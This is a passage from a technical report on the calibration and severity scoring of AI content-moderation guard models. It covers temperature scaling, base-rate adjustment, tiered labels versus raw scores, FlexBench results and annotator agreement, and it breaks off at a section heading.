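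These averages combine very different results from different datasets. Llama Guard 4's ECE was 3.4% on one set of responses and 27.1% on another. The average for a single guard also differs between studies. For Llama Guard 3, Lek and colleagues report 9.5%, Hu reports 15.5%, and Liu and colleagues report 16.1% for prompts and 24% for responses. So deployers would learn very little from a vendor's advertised calibration error if the vendor didn't name the test data.

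None of these figures describes the filters that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial services because their scores "cannot be simply interpreted as probability".

### Repairing the scores

Temperature scaling is the simplest repair. It converts a score p into log-odds, divides them by a number T called the temperature, and converts the result back into a probability:

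log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds / T))

A temperature T above 1 moves every score towards 0.5. With T = 2.7, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85, and with T = 9 it becomes 0.62. The tester chooses the T that best fits a set of labelled texts. Scores keep their order and stay on the same side of 0.5, so a filter that blocks at 0.5 makes the same decisions as before. A deployer with any other threshold will block different texts.

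Hu fitted a temperature T for each of six general-purpose language models acting as moderators. The models judged about 200 texts, half of them harmful, from each of seven public benchmarks. Hu used half of the pooled texts to choose T and the other half to measure the result, and repeated this with 20 random splits. The last two columns of the table show each model's share of wrong verdicts on all texts and on the half it was most confident about.

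| Model | ECE before | Temperature | ECE after | Errors, all texts | Errors, most confident half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.5% | 5.9 | 3.8% | 13.6% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 16.9% | 6.2 | 3.7% | 17.3% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 8.1 | 5.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 19.8% | 5.7 | 3.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 12.5% | 2.7 | 4.8% | 32.2% | 24.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8% | 9.0 | 11.8% | 46.4% | 33.2% |

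All six models were overconfident, and applying a single temperature to each model cut its expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6. Llama-3.1-8B improved but remained the worst calibrated. It flagged 85% of harmless texts, and temperature scaling can make those verdicts less confident but can't reverse them.

The last column shows the effect of having the model abstain on the half of the texts it is least confident about and sending those to human reviewers. The error rate on the remaining texts would fall by two-thirds for Qwen2.5-32B, but by less than a quarter for OLMo-2-7B. Temperature scaling doesn't change these results, because the same texts remain in the less confident half. A deployer who wants to use reviewers well should therefore look for a model that reliably gives lower confidence to the texts it gets wrong, even if its ECE is mediocre.

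Temperature scaling works much less well when the labelled texts used to set the temperature differ from the filter's traffic. Liu and colleagues chose the temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. Llama Guard 3's average ECE fell from 24% to 22% on responses and stayed at 16.1% on prompts, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Isotonic regression can raise some scores and lower others, so it can correct errors that a single temperature can't. Vidgen and colleagues found that it gave similar results to their own method, which fits a smooth curve and shows how uncertain the curve is at each point. They fitted the curve to 80% of the tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared error, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. By the time they reached 1,000 tweets, adding more labels helped less.

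Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The tester gives the guard a meaningless input, such as a single space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% chance of being safe. To remove the supposed bias, the tester divides each text's "safe" probability by 0.905 and its "unsafe" probability by 0.095, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. An unsafe score of 0.3 becomes 0.80.

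The method assumes that a blank prompt should score 0.5, although a blank prompt is safe. It reduced the average ECE on prompts for five of the six guards that Liu and colleagues tested, mostly by a small amount. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction is very large, and its ECE rose from 14.4% to 24.1%.

Vendors can also improve calibration during training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) describes training intended to make guards respond to a text's meaning rather than its wording. This training reduced the ECE of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40% on one benchmark, but the larger model still had an ECE of about 23% or more. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, did better with ResponseGuard, a small guard for text and images that produces a score directly, without generating text. Its ECE was 4.3%, and rescaling with a single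 temperature reduced it to 1.5%. That is accurate enough for most deployers to use the score as a probability, at least on traffic similar to the test data.

### When nearly every score is 0 or 1

Na compared ResponseGuard with a reasoning guard, which writes out an argument before giving its verdict. The two detected harmful responses about equally well, but 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were saturated, meaning they were 0 or 1. When Na allowed only 1% of harmless texts to be blocked, the reasoning guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful texts it catches. Too many harmless texts had the same top score as the harmful ones, so no threshold could separate them.

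Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in *Reasoning's Razor*, an Apple study that compared models with and without reasoning. Reasoning improved overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-positive rate, a safety classifier caught 13.8% of harmful texts with reasoning and 40% without it. In one example, the model gave a harmless text a 9% chance of being unsafe before reasoning and 99% after. Combining the scores from both modes recovered most of the benefits of each.

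If a guard's scores are saturated, converting them into tiers loses almost no information. With 99.8% of scores at 0 or 1, only 20 texts in 10,000 can fall in between, so nearly all texts would be rated negligible or high. The main advantage of a score is that the deployer can choose a threshold, but here moving it would hardly change what the filter blocks.

Not every commercial filter appears to be saturated. Some of the sample scores in Google's manual are well away from 0 and 1, which would be rare for a saturated classifier. But a handful of samples is too few to tell how common such scores are. A future version of a filter could also be more saturated than the current one, especially if the vendor switches to a reasoning model.

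A coarse scale can be better calibrated than a fine one. Hu also asked the models to state their confidence as a whole number from 1 to 10, which is effectively a set of ten tiers. The stated confidence had a lower ECE than the word probabilities for all six models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 8.6%, compared with 19.5% for the word probabilities.

However, the stated numbers were slightly worse at ranking the errors. Chegini and colleagues found that, on several datasets, classifiers that stated their confidence caught no harmful texts when the false-positive rate was limited to 1%. The likely reason is that many texts receive the same stated confidence. If 3% of harmless texts share the highest confidence level, a deployer can block that whole level or none of it, and only blocking none of it keeps the false-positive rate within 1%.

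### The same score on different traffic

Calibration doesn't transfer between products mainly because their base rates differ. Suppose a filter rates half of harmful texts "high", but only 1% of harmless ones. A harmful text is then 50 times as likely as a harmless one to get the label, so the label multiplies the odds of harm by 50. The probability that a text rated "high" is harmful therefore depends on how common harmful texts are in the product.

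On a platform where 10% of texts are harmful, the odds that a text is harmful start at 1 to 9. A high rating multiplies them by 50, giving 50 to 9, so about 85% of the texts rated high are harmful. In a homework app where 0.1% of texts are harmful, the filter is equally good at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, but the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 50 to 999, so only 4.8% of the texts rated high are harmful. A deployer who blocks them stops about 20 harmless texts for each harmful one.

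Scores have the same problem, but a deployer who knows both base rates can correct them. If p is a calibrated score at an old base rate π, the score p′ for a new base rate π′ is given by

p′ / (1 − p′) = p / (1 − p) × [π′ / (1 − π′)] ÷ [π / (1 − π)]

To adjust a score for a new base rate, the deployer multiplies the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones. Half the texts in Hu's tests are harmful, so the old base-rate odds are 1 to 1. A score of 0.9, calibrated on those texts, has odds of 9 to 1. The adjusted probability is about 8% where 1% of traffic is harmful, and about 0.9% where 0.1% is harmful. Lek and colleagues explicitly make a similar assumption in their guard, which calculates the probability of harm as if safe and unsafe texts were equally common.

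The correction changes thresholds a lot. A deployer who considers a miss four times as bad as a false block should block texts with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. If the scores were calibrated on a half-harmful test set and only 0.1% of the deployer's traffic is harmful, that 20% threshold becomes 0.996 on the uncorrected scale. Saturated scores bunch together there, and it is far above the point where Google's "high" tier seems to begin, although nobody outside Google knows the base rate behind those scores.

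The formula works only if the harmful texts in the new traffic resemble those in the old, and likewise for harmless texts, but often they don't. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tests guards on Southeast Asian languages and cultures, found that Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma 9B had their best F1 scores at a threshold of around 0.1, not the usual 0.5. A deployer in Jakarta who kept the default would miss many harmful texts that scored between 0.1 and 0.5.

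The base rate can also determine which model is best. Hu calculates a weighted error per text by multiplying the false-block rate by the share of harmless texts, then adding the miss rate times the share of harmful texts times how many times worse a miss is than a false block. OLMo-2-7B blocks 9.8% of harmless texts and misses 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5-32B blocks 18.6% and misses 8.7%. If 5% of texts are harmful and a miss is as bad as a false block, the weighted error is 0.12 for OLMo and 0.18 for Qwen. If a miss is ten times as bad, it is 0.36 for OLMo and 0.22 for Qwen. A company that picked Qwen for its accuracy on a balanced test could therefore be using the wrong model. These figures assume that each model blocks at its own default threshold, and a deployer who can adjust the threshold has less reason to switch models.

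People also disagree about what is harmful, so a score can be calibrated only to a particular definition of harm. When Vidgen and colleagues gave the same 1,000 tweets to five annotators with weeks of training, the strictest marked 103 as toxic and the most lenient marked 12. A score calibrated to the strictest annotator would be, on average, more than eight times too high for the most lenient. Kumar and colleagues report that tuning a toxicity classifier to individual people improved its accuracy by an average of 86%, which suggests that much of what looks like classifier error is disagreement between readers.

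Benchmark labels have the same weakness. Hu had two language models from different companies relabel 150 of the test texts. On the Aegis benchmark's texts, the two models' labels agreed almost perfectly with each other (0.91 out of 1) but much less with the official labels (0.68 and 0.61). This is weak evidence because there were only 25 texts from each benchmark, but a guard calibrated to the Aegis labels could look miscalibrated to someone who would label the texts as the models did.

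### Auditing the tiers

A deployer that receives only tiers can still estimate how much of its own traffic in each tier is harmful. It can draw a random sample from each tier and have people label the texts by its own definition of harm. The annotators shouldn't see the tiers, because a label of "high" would influence them. Sampling each tier separately, as Vidgen and colleagues did with their score bands, is better than sampling all traffic together, which would yield almost nothing from the upper tiers. If the filter withholds blocked answers, as the Gemini API does, the deployer has to collect the sample with blocking turned off and ratings turned on.

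The table shows what an audit might find for a product with 100,000 texts a week. The last column follows from the formula for the best threshold.

| Tier | Texts | Share harmful | Harmful texts | Block if a miss is worse than this many false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 97,000 | 0.1% | 97 | 999 |
| Low | 2,000 | 2% | 40 | 49 |
| Medium | 800 | 10% | 80 | 9 |
| High | 200 | 40% | 80 | 1.5 |

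A deployer who considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false block should block the medium and high tiers and allow the rest. This decision doesn't depend on the vendor's labels or the calibration of the hidden score, because the audit measured how often the texts in each tier are harmful. The table also shows that the base rate of harmful texts is about 0.3% and that a third of them are in the tier labelled negligible.

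A small sample is enough to audit the upper tiers. If 30 of 200 medium texts turn out to be harmful, the true share is probably between 11% and 21%, which is precise enough for most decisions. The lowest tier needs a much larger sample because harmful texts are so rare there. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of its texts are harmful, a deployer needs to check about 3,000 and find no harmful ones. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of finding none in n texts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is 2,995. If one text turns out to be harmful, the deployer needs to check about 4,700 in total and find no others. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes only about 300 texts, if none are harmful.

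At 30 seconds per text, one person would need 25 hours to label 3,000 texts. A large company can afford that, but the deployer may need a separate audit for each category and a new one whenever the vendor changes the filter or the product attracts different users. The labels also have to be extremely accurate. If an annotator wrongly marks one in 500 harmless texts as harmful, a tier with no harmful texts will appear to contain 0.2% harmful texts, twice the limit.

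An audit also measures only a tier's average chance of harm. In the earlier example, with 1,000 texts at a 5% chance of harm and 9,000 at 0.1%, the audit would measure about 0.6% for the negligible tier. The children's tutor has a threshold of 1%, so it would allow the whole tier, including the 1,000 texts it should block. Only a score, or a second classifier run on the same texts, could separate those 1,000 from the rest.

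Some deployers can't do an audit because contracts or privacy rules forbid anyone to read what users write. In *CorrectGuard*, a Microsoft study, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) had another model estimate whether the guard's verdict on each text was right. They trained these estimators on public datasets and tested them on a dataset left out of training, repeating this for 13 datasets and three guards. The estimators were poorly calibrated, with an average ECE of 20.6% at best, but they ranked the verdicts fairly well. If a deployer could tolerate errors in 15% of the verdicts it accepted, the best estimators would let it accept between 37.5% and 52% of all verdicts, depending on the guard, and send the rest to a stronger model. Faulkner and colleagues advise against treating the estimates as the guard's accuracy in production, so a deployer would still need some texts that people are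 allowed to read in order to choose the cut-off.

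## Does scoring severity improve blocking decisions in tests?

A filter that ignores severity would lose little if severe texts reliably received higher probabilities of harm than mild ones, because the probability would then also be a rough measure of severity.

### Does probability already carry severity?

Yin and colleagues tested whether scoring severity improves blocking decisions, using answers of known severity. Models trained to be safe rarely write harmful answers, so the researchers retrained one on 300 harmful examples until it wrote them. They then had chat models rewrite its answers at each of BingoGuard's four severity levels. Human annotators kept only the rewrites that matched their intended level, and some of these became the test set of 988 answers.

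Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard gave the word "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 for harmful answers at every severity level. These averages must cover only the answers that the guards flagged, because Llama Guard 3 flagged just 10% of the mildest ones. Severity therefore strongly affects whether a guard flags an answer, but the probability is a poor indicator of how harmful a flagged answer is. For Llama Guard 3 and MD-Judge, the average didn't even rise steadily with severity.

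Yin and colleagues checked whether each guard's probabilities ranked the answers to a question by severity, using the 279 test questions that had more than one answer. The ranking was wrong for 56 questions (20%) with Llama Guard 3, 70 (25%) with MD-Judge and 80 (29%) with BingoGuard. Random scores would get at least half of them wrong, so the probabilities carry some information about severity. But a deployer who used them as severity scores would often block the milder of two answers and allow the worse one.

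BingoGuard did worst on this check even though its training included severity, probably because it learned to report the level as a separate output. When asked for the level, it had an average F1 of 78%, while GPT-4o scored 44% from instructions alone and 54% with five examples. So a guard can learn to rate severity, but its probability of "unsafe" is not a good measure of it.

### A benchmark with three levels of strictness

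A severity rating is useful to a deployer only if it leads to better blocking. Ding and colleagues built FlexBench to test this. It contains 2,000 prompts and 2,000 responses in five tiers: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. Under the strict rule, a filter should block everything that isn't benign. The moderate rule also allows the low tier, and the loose rule allows the moderate tier as well. Blocking a gory paragraph could therefore be correct under the strict rule but wrong under the loose one.

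FlexGuard, the researchers' own guard, scores each text from 0 to 100, with 20 points for each tier. To train it, they had a large language model score texts from two public datasets using a detailed rubric. For prompts, the rubric starts from the middle of a tier (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and adds points for things like clear intent, so differences within a tier come from a few fixed bonuses.

The datasets' existing safe and unsafe labels sometimes conflicted with the scores. Ding and colleagues therefore squeezed the scores of safe texts into the range from 0 to 40 and those of unsafe texts into the range from 40 to 100, a step they call "calibration". They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the scores and the reasoning behind them. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for choosing the right category and a score close to the target.

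The table shows F1 scores in percent. Ding and colleagues fitted a separate threshold for each rule on 400 other texts for the open guard models, but gave GPT-5 a written version of each rule instead. The scores in the first row follow from the mix of tiers in the test.

| Filter | Prompts: strict | Moderate | Loose | Responses: strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
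| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 74.8 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
| FlexGuard, fixed cut points | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 75.8 | 83.2 | 77.0 |
| FlexGuard, fitted thresholds | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |

Qwen3Guard, from Alibaba's Qwen team, falls from 83.0 on prompts under the strict rule to 67.1 under the loose one. Ding and colleagues treat such swings as evidence that guards trained on safe and unsafe labels can't adapt to a different standard. Much of this fall could come from the way F1 works, however:

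F1 = 2 × correct blocks / (2 × correct blocks + false blocks + misses)

Half of the texts are harmful under the strict rule but only a quarter are under the loose one, which leaves more acceptable texts for the filter to block by mistake. A filter that catches 83% of harmful texts and wrongly blocks 17% of the rest has an F1 of 83 under the strict rule, but the same error rates give an F1 of 71 under the loose rule. That accounts for 12 of the 16 points that Qwen3Guard lost. By the same calculation, FlexGuard with fitted thresholds should have dropped from 84.0 to about 72, but it scored 78.3, so it seems to be better at separating the more severe prompts from the rest.

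Some of the other guards look worse than they are. WildGuard scored 54.5 on responses under the moderate rule, exactly what blocking everything would score, so its fitted threshold was presumably low enough to block every response. With its ordinary safe and unsafe verdicts, it scored 77.5. For Llama Guard 3 on prompts under the strict rule, however, the ordinary verdicts scored only 48.3, while blocking everything scored 66.7. No real product could use a filter that blocks everything, but such a filter can get a higher F1 than a selective one when half the test set is harmful.

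FlexGuard's lead over GPT-5 on responses is also smaller than Ding and colleagues claim. They report an advantage of 9.64%, but the averages in their table are 80.3 for FlexGuard and 77.4 for GPT-5, a lead of 2.9 points, or 3.7%. Qwen3Guard is slightly closer to FlexGuard, averaging 77.8, if it uses its more lenient built-in setting throughout.

GPT-5's results depend on how closely it followed the written rules. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) found that language models often don't follow such rules. They gave 13 models a safety policy and then changed it. One new version made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, even neutral information, which amounts to lowering the severity threshold to its minimum. Another allowed all mentions of self-harm and banned all mentions of sexual content. On 779 examples in four languages, the new policies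 should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%.

Most of the models correctly applied an absurd policy that banned only ball sports, so they had no general difficulty following instructions. When Alloula and colleagues kept the altered policies but called the two classes "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. The models apparently attach a fixed meaning to "unsafe". A deployer who wants a stricter filter may therefore do better by moving a threshold on a severity score than by rewriting the policy.

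### Fixed cut points against free thresholds

The last two rows of the table nearly isolate how much coarse tiers lower F1, because they use the same texts and model and differ only in the threshold. With fixed cut points at 20, 40 and 60, the official tier boundaries, FlexGuard's average F1 is 80.3 on prompts and 78.7 on responses. With freely chosen thresholds, the averages are about a point and a half higher, at 81.8 and 80.3.

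The free thresholds don't always do better. Under the moderate rule, the fixed cut point scores about half a point higher on both prompts and responses. A threshold that happens to suit 400 texts won't be exactly right for 2,000 others, and the official border at 40 seems to have been well placed already.

The largest gap in F1 is for responses under the loose rule, where the fixed cut point scores 77.0 and the fitted one 82.4. A deployer would probably notice the difference in false blocks. If both thresholds catch 85% of the 500 responses that the filter should block, the F1 scores imply that the fixed cut point wrongly blocks about 180 of the 1,500 acceptable responses and the fitted one about 110.

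Squeezing the training scores may have caused this gap. If the language model gave a response 50 points, in the middle of the moderate tier, and the dataset labeled it unsafe, its training score became 40 + 0.6 × 50, or 70. The loose rule should allow moderate responses, but a cut point of 60 blocks this one. For texts labeled unsafe, the squeezing moved the border between moderate and high from 60 to 76. If so, the tiers failed because a border was in the wrong place, and moving it would recover most of the loss without adding tiers.

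The comparison also favors tiers because FlexBench defines its three rules by the same tiers as FlexGuard's rubric, so every hypothetical deployer in the test draws the line at an existing tier boundary. A deployer whose boundary falls in the middle of the moderate tier could lose more by using tiers.

Qwen3Guard allows a similar comparison because it can produce either a score or one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. With the labels, a deployer can block both controversial and unsafe content, or only unsafe content. On FlexBench prompts, picking the better of these two settings for each rule gives an average F1 of 73.6, compared with 75.1 for fitted thresholds on the score. On responses, the labels do better, with 77.8 compared with 76.6. The comparison slightly favours the labels because the settings were chosen after seeing the test results. Still, a deployer with two well-placed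 cut points seems to lose little or nothing by using labels instead of the score.

Few other studies compare fine and coarse versions of the same rating. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used a severity score to predict which patients would die, and compared scales of 1 to 100, 1 to 20 and 1 to 5. The 100-point scale had the best accuracy and F1, but the 20-point scale caught the largest share of the patients who died. A deployer more worried about misses than false blocks might therefore have chosen the 20-point scale.

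### Severity matters more than precision

Ding and colleagues also trained simpler versions of FlexGuard, which help separate the benefit of a finer scale from the benefit of severity information. The table gives the average F1 over the three rules.

| What the model learned from | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe labels | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Random scores, low for safe texts and high for unsafe ones | 64.6 | 58.5 |
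| Severity scores, squeezed to agree with the labels | 77.9 | 77.7 |
| The same, plus reinforcement learning (the full FlexGuard) | 81.8 | 80.3 |

The random scores are fine-grained, averaging 20 for safe texts and 80 for unsafe ones, but whether a harmful text gets 75 or 85 is chance. A model trained on them did no better on prompts than one trained on plain labels, and it did worse on responses. Real severity scores raised average performance by more than 13 points on both prompts and responses, roughly nine times the point and a half gained from being able to choose a threshold.

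Another row in the same table, for severity scores before squeezing, can't be right because it lists an average of 67.0 on prompts but a worst result of 73.1, and an average can't be lower than the worst result. The comparison above doesn't depend on that row.

A more serious problem is that FlexGuard's training scores and the test's labels came from nearly the same source. The language model that drafted FlexBench's labels agreed with the annotators on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of responses. The model that scored FlexGuard's training texts has the same two agreement rates, so it was probably the same model. FlexGuard may therefore have learned that model's scoring patterns as well as a general sense of severity, whereas the other guards were not trained on its scores.

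On public benchmarks that only distinguish safe from unsafe, FlexGuard's advantage almost disappears. Its scores average 84.2 on prompts, just behind BingoGuard's 84.4. On responses they average 87.6, the same as Qwen3Guard on its lenient setting (Ding and colleagues print 88.3, which doesn't match the individual scores). Similarly, when Yin and colleagues trained BingoGuard without the severity task, it detected 78.9% of the harmful answers in their test, compared with 79.2% with the task, although they claim in their abstract that severity training significantly improves detection. Learning about severity apparently helps little at the usual threshold between safe and unsafe, but it does help when a deployer wants a different threshold.

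Good results on FlexBench could also partly reflect which words tend to appear in severe texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a classifier that only counts words. On responses under the strict rule, it scored a harmful text higher than an acceptable one 80% of the time, the same rate as Qwen3Guard.

None of these comparisons measures expected harm. F1 counts a missed insult and a missed bomb recipe as one miss each, so it can't show whether a filter catches the worst texts, even on a benchmark built around severity. Weighting misses by severity can change which guard looks best. In Yin and colleagues' test, GPT-4o detected 76.5% of the harmful answers and Google's ShieldGemma 75.5%, but at the highest severity level ShieldGemma detected 94.3% and GPT-4o 93.3%. If each level were ten times as bad as the one below, and all four were equally common, ShieldGemma would let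 through about 13% less harm than GPT-4o. A one-point lead on so few answers could easily be luck, but the example shows how much the comparison depends on the highest level.

### Scales that mix severity with something else

Qwen (2025) calls safe, controversial and unsafe "severity levels", but defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness may depend on context, or about which applications may disagree. That definition describes disagreement about a text, which can be divisive without being mild. For example, advice on obtaining abortion pills might be essential in one country and a crime in another.

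Qwen's labelling method also has little to do with severity. The team trained two models on half of the data, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe examples, so that one was stricter. Both models then labelled the other half, and the team labelled a text "controversial" when the two disagreed. The label therefore marks texts close to the classifier's boundary, much like a medium probability tier.

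The middle tier is still useful because public benchmarks differ in strictness, and the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard does much better when its setting matches the benchmark's. On the lenient ToxicChat benchmark, it had an F1 of 80.9 when it allowed controversial prompts and 66.2 when it blocked them. On the stricter Aegis benchmark, the figures were 75.3 and 90.9. A version trained with only two labels scored between the two settings on both benchmarks. With the better setting chosen for each benchmark, the third label raises the average by 3.6 points on prompts and 1.3 on responses. But Qwen didn't give the two-label version an adjustable threshold, which might have produced a similar gain.

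In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a five-level scale in a similar way for conversations that include images. For prompts and responses, they ran three existing guards, which can produce 12 combinations of verdicts, and sorted the combinations into levels by how often texts with each combination turned out to be unsafe. The levels range from texts that all three guards labeled safe to texts that all three labeled unsafe. The result is closer to a set of probability tiers than a measure of severity, because all three guards can label a minor insult unsafe.

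Wang and colleagues then compared training on two labels, training on five levels, and turning the five levels into a continuous score. Moving from two labels to five levels improved results the most, and the continuous score added a smaller improvement. As with FlexGuard, the extra information in the labels mattered more than the precision of the output. The test benchmarks only had safe and unsafe labels, so the comparison doesn't show whether the scale helps when standards differ.

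*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, gives each response to a jailbreak attempt two severity scores. Legitimization measures whether the response treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, from 0 for condemning it to 2 for endorsing it or complying as if the request were routine. Enablement measures practical help, from 0 for none to 2 for specific instructions that make the harm easier to carry out. A response breaks the standard if either score is 2. For privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts.

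The two scores can distinguish cases that a single scale would treat alike. A response that condemns bomb-making and then explains how to do it gets 0 for legitimization and 2 for enablement, so the disapproval doesn't offset the instructions. The rule works like Google's method of blocking when either tier reaches the threshold, and it has a similar weakness, because a response that scores 1 on both scales always passes. Both MLCommons scores describe what the response does and are not probabilities. The automated evaluator returns only a final verdict, with no measure of confidence, so a deployer couldn't use it to calculate expected harm.

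### How reliably do people rate severity?

The accuracy of a severity score is limited by the human judgements behind it. Nine reviewers rated the same 40 responses for the MLCommons benchmark. Their agreement was 0.88 out of 1 for the final verdict but only 0.54 for legitimization and 0.63 for enablement. Reviewers can disagree about these parts and still reach the same verdict, because a response scored 2 on either part and 0 on the other breaks the standard. A single reviewer rated most of the other responses that Maple and colleagues used to tune the evaluator, so nobody knows how much a second reviewer would have changed those scores.

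*DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, found a similar gap. Agreement was 0.63 on whether a prompt was harmful and between 0.43 and 0.56 on different aspects of severity. Although the four annotators ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order, their typical ratings ranged from 2 for the most lenient to 4 for the strictest. If every prompt rated 3 or higher were blocked, the most lenient annotator's ratings would allow most of the prompts and the strictest annotator's would block most of them.

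Most disagreements between annotators about how harmful an answer is are small. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), annotators rating answers from eight model releases disagreed most often about whether an answer was mildly harmful or not harmful at all, and almost never chose opposite ends of the scale. Yin and colleagues' annotators also tended to disagree by small amounts, since their agreement of 0.67 falls to 0.53 if near misses count as much as large disagreements. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) reports higher agreement, at 0.80, but for one of the models tested, more than a fifth of the disagreements were near the top of the scale, where mistakes have the worst consequences.

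Even a small disagreement about severity changes a filter's decision when the scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A deployer who blocks only extreme content can mostly ignore disagreements about what counts as mild, but the filter on a children's tutor depends on that distinction.

Language models give more consistent ratings than people, but they can share a bias. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared how people and nine language models rated hateful comments. The models agreed with each other more than people did on eight of nine questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or dehumanising. They agreed less than people did on the question about genocide (0.55 versus 0.64), which is probably the most severe of the nine. *StereoTales* (2026), which had 23 models rate how harmful various stereotypes were, found that Google's models gave lower ratings than people on almost every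 topic, sometimes by about a full point. Several OpenAI models were close to the human ratings or slightly above them. Training a guard on one model's severity scores, as Ding and colleagues did, therefore also copies that model's strictness.

To test whether people notice small differences in a guard's scores, Wang and colleagues asked five annotators to choose the riskier example in 600 pairs, or call a tie. When the scores were at least 50 points apart on the guard's 100-point scale, people agreed with its order 97% of the time. With a gap of 15 to 30 points, they agreed 87% of the time. When the gap was under 5 points, they agreed on 34% of pairs, called about 38% a tie and chose the opposite order for the remaining 28%. A deployer who moves the threshold from 62 to 65 will change which texts the filter blocks, but people would hardly be able to tell that the newly allowed texts are milder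 than those scoring just above 65.

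## When is a label better than a number?

Google's AI Studio, a website for trying out Gemini models, has a filter setting called "Block few" that blocks only content rated high. Google explains the setting in one sentence. A deployer who receives raw scores has to choose a threshold for each category instead. The formula for the best threshold helps only if the deployer has decided how bad a miss is compared with a false block, and many small companies have probably never done so.

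Labels are easier to configure, but a vendor can offer the same menu of settings to deployers who also get the score. The names of the settings can also mislead, since "Block few" will block many texts on a forum full of abuse. No study seems to compare the settings developers choose from a menu with those they choose on a numerical scale, so it is unknown whether the easier method leads to better choices.

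### False precision

Unlike the label "medium", a score of 0.716 looks like a careful measurement even if the classifier is badly calibrated. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) says many professions prefer words to numbers for this reason. It describes an eight-year trial in a Canadian intelligence unit, where analysts had to put a number beside each verbal judgement. The analysts resisted at first because readers might think the numbers had been calculated scientifically. They got used to it, and Barnes, who ran the trial, reported that the numbers drew more attention to the judgements and made the uncertainty clearer.

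Replacing a number with a label makes a bad estimate harder to detect but no more accurate. Vidgen and colleagues could show that Perspective's 0.7 was far too high for their tweets because 0.7 is a definite claim. They could not have tested an undefined "high". *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) mentions an old suggestion that some forecasters like words because words are harder to check. A vendor that worries about false precision can round its scores or give a range, such as 0.6 to 0.8, and still make a testable claim.

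A label is also less useful than a score to people probing the filter for gaps, but this is mostly a reason to hide scores from the product's users, not from its deployer.

### Does any vendor promise that "high" will keep its meaning?

Tiers have an advantage when a classifier changes, because the vendor can adjust the cut points to match. Suppose a new version scores everything a little lower, giving 0.8 to texts that used to get 0.9. If the cut point for "high" was 0.85, the vendor can move it to 0.75, and a deployer who blocks high-rated content will notice nothing. A deployer who blocks raw scores above 0.85 would start letting those texts through. The vendor could also prevent this by adjusting the scores themselves, as Jigsaw did to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off for Perspective.

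None of the main vendors appears to promise that its tiers will keep a stable meaning. Google says its adjustable filters are not versioned separately from the model, so a deployer can't move to a new model and keep the old filter. Google's guide for app developers lists Gemini 4 Argon, 3.8 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.6 Flash among the supported models, so four apps with identical settings, each on a different model, could be running four different filters. OpenAI came closest to promising this in a 2024 statement about thresholds, which its current guide no longer fully supports. Microsoft publishes example texts for each severity level, so deployers at least have something to compare new results with.

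A vendor that promises a stable label would also have to specify what stays the same. "High" could always mean that about 80% of the texts with that label are harmful, or it could always mean the riskiest 1% of traffic. If the share of harmful texts in a product doubles, the vendor can't keep both meanings fixed. It also can't guarantee the 80% figure for every deployer, because that figure depends on each product's base rate. It can only keep the figure fixed on its own test set.

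Deployers can check for changes themselves by keeping a few hundred labelled texts and running them through the filter whenever the model changes. They would see a general drift straight away with scores, but with tiers they would see it only when texts crossed a cut point.

### How people read probability words

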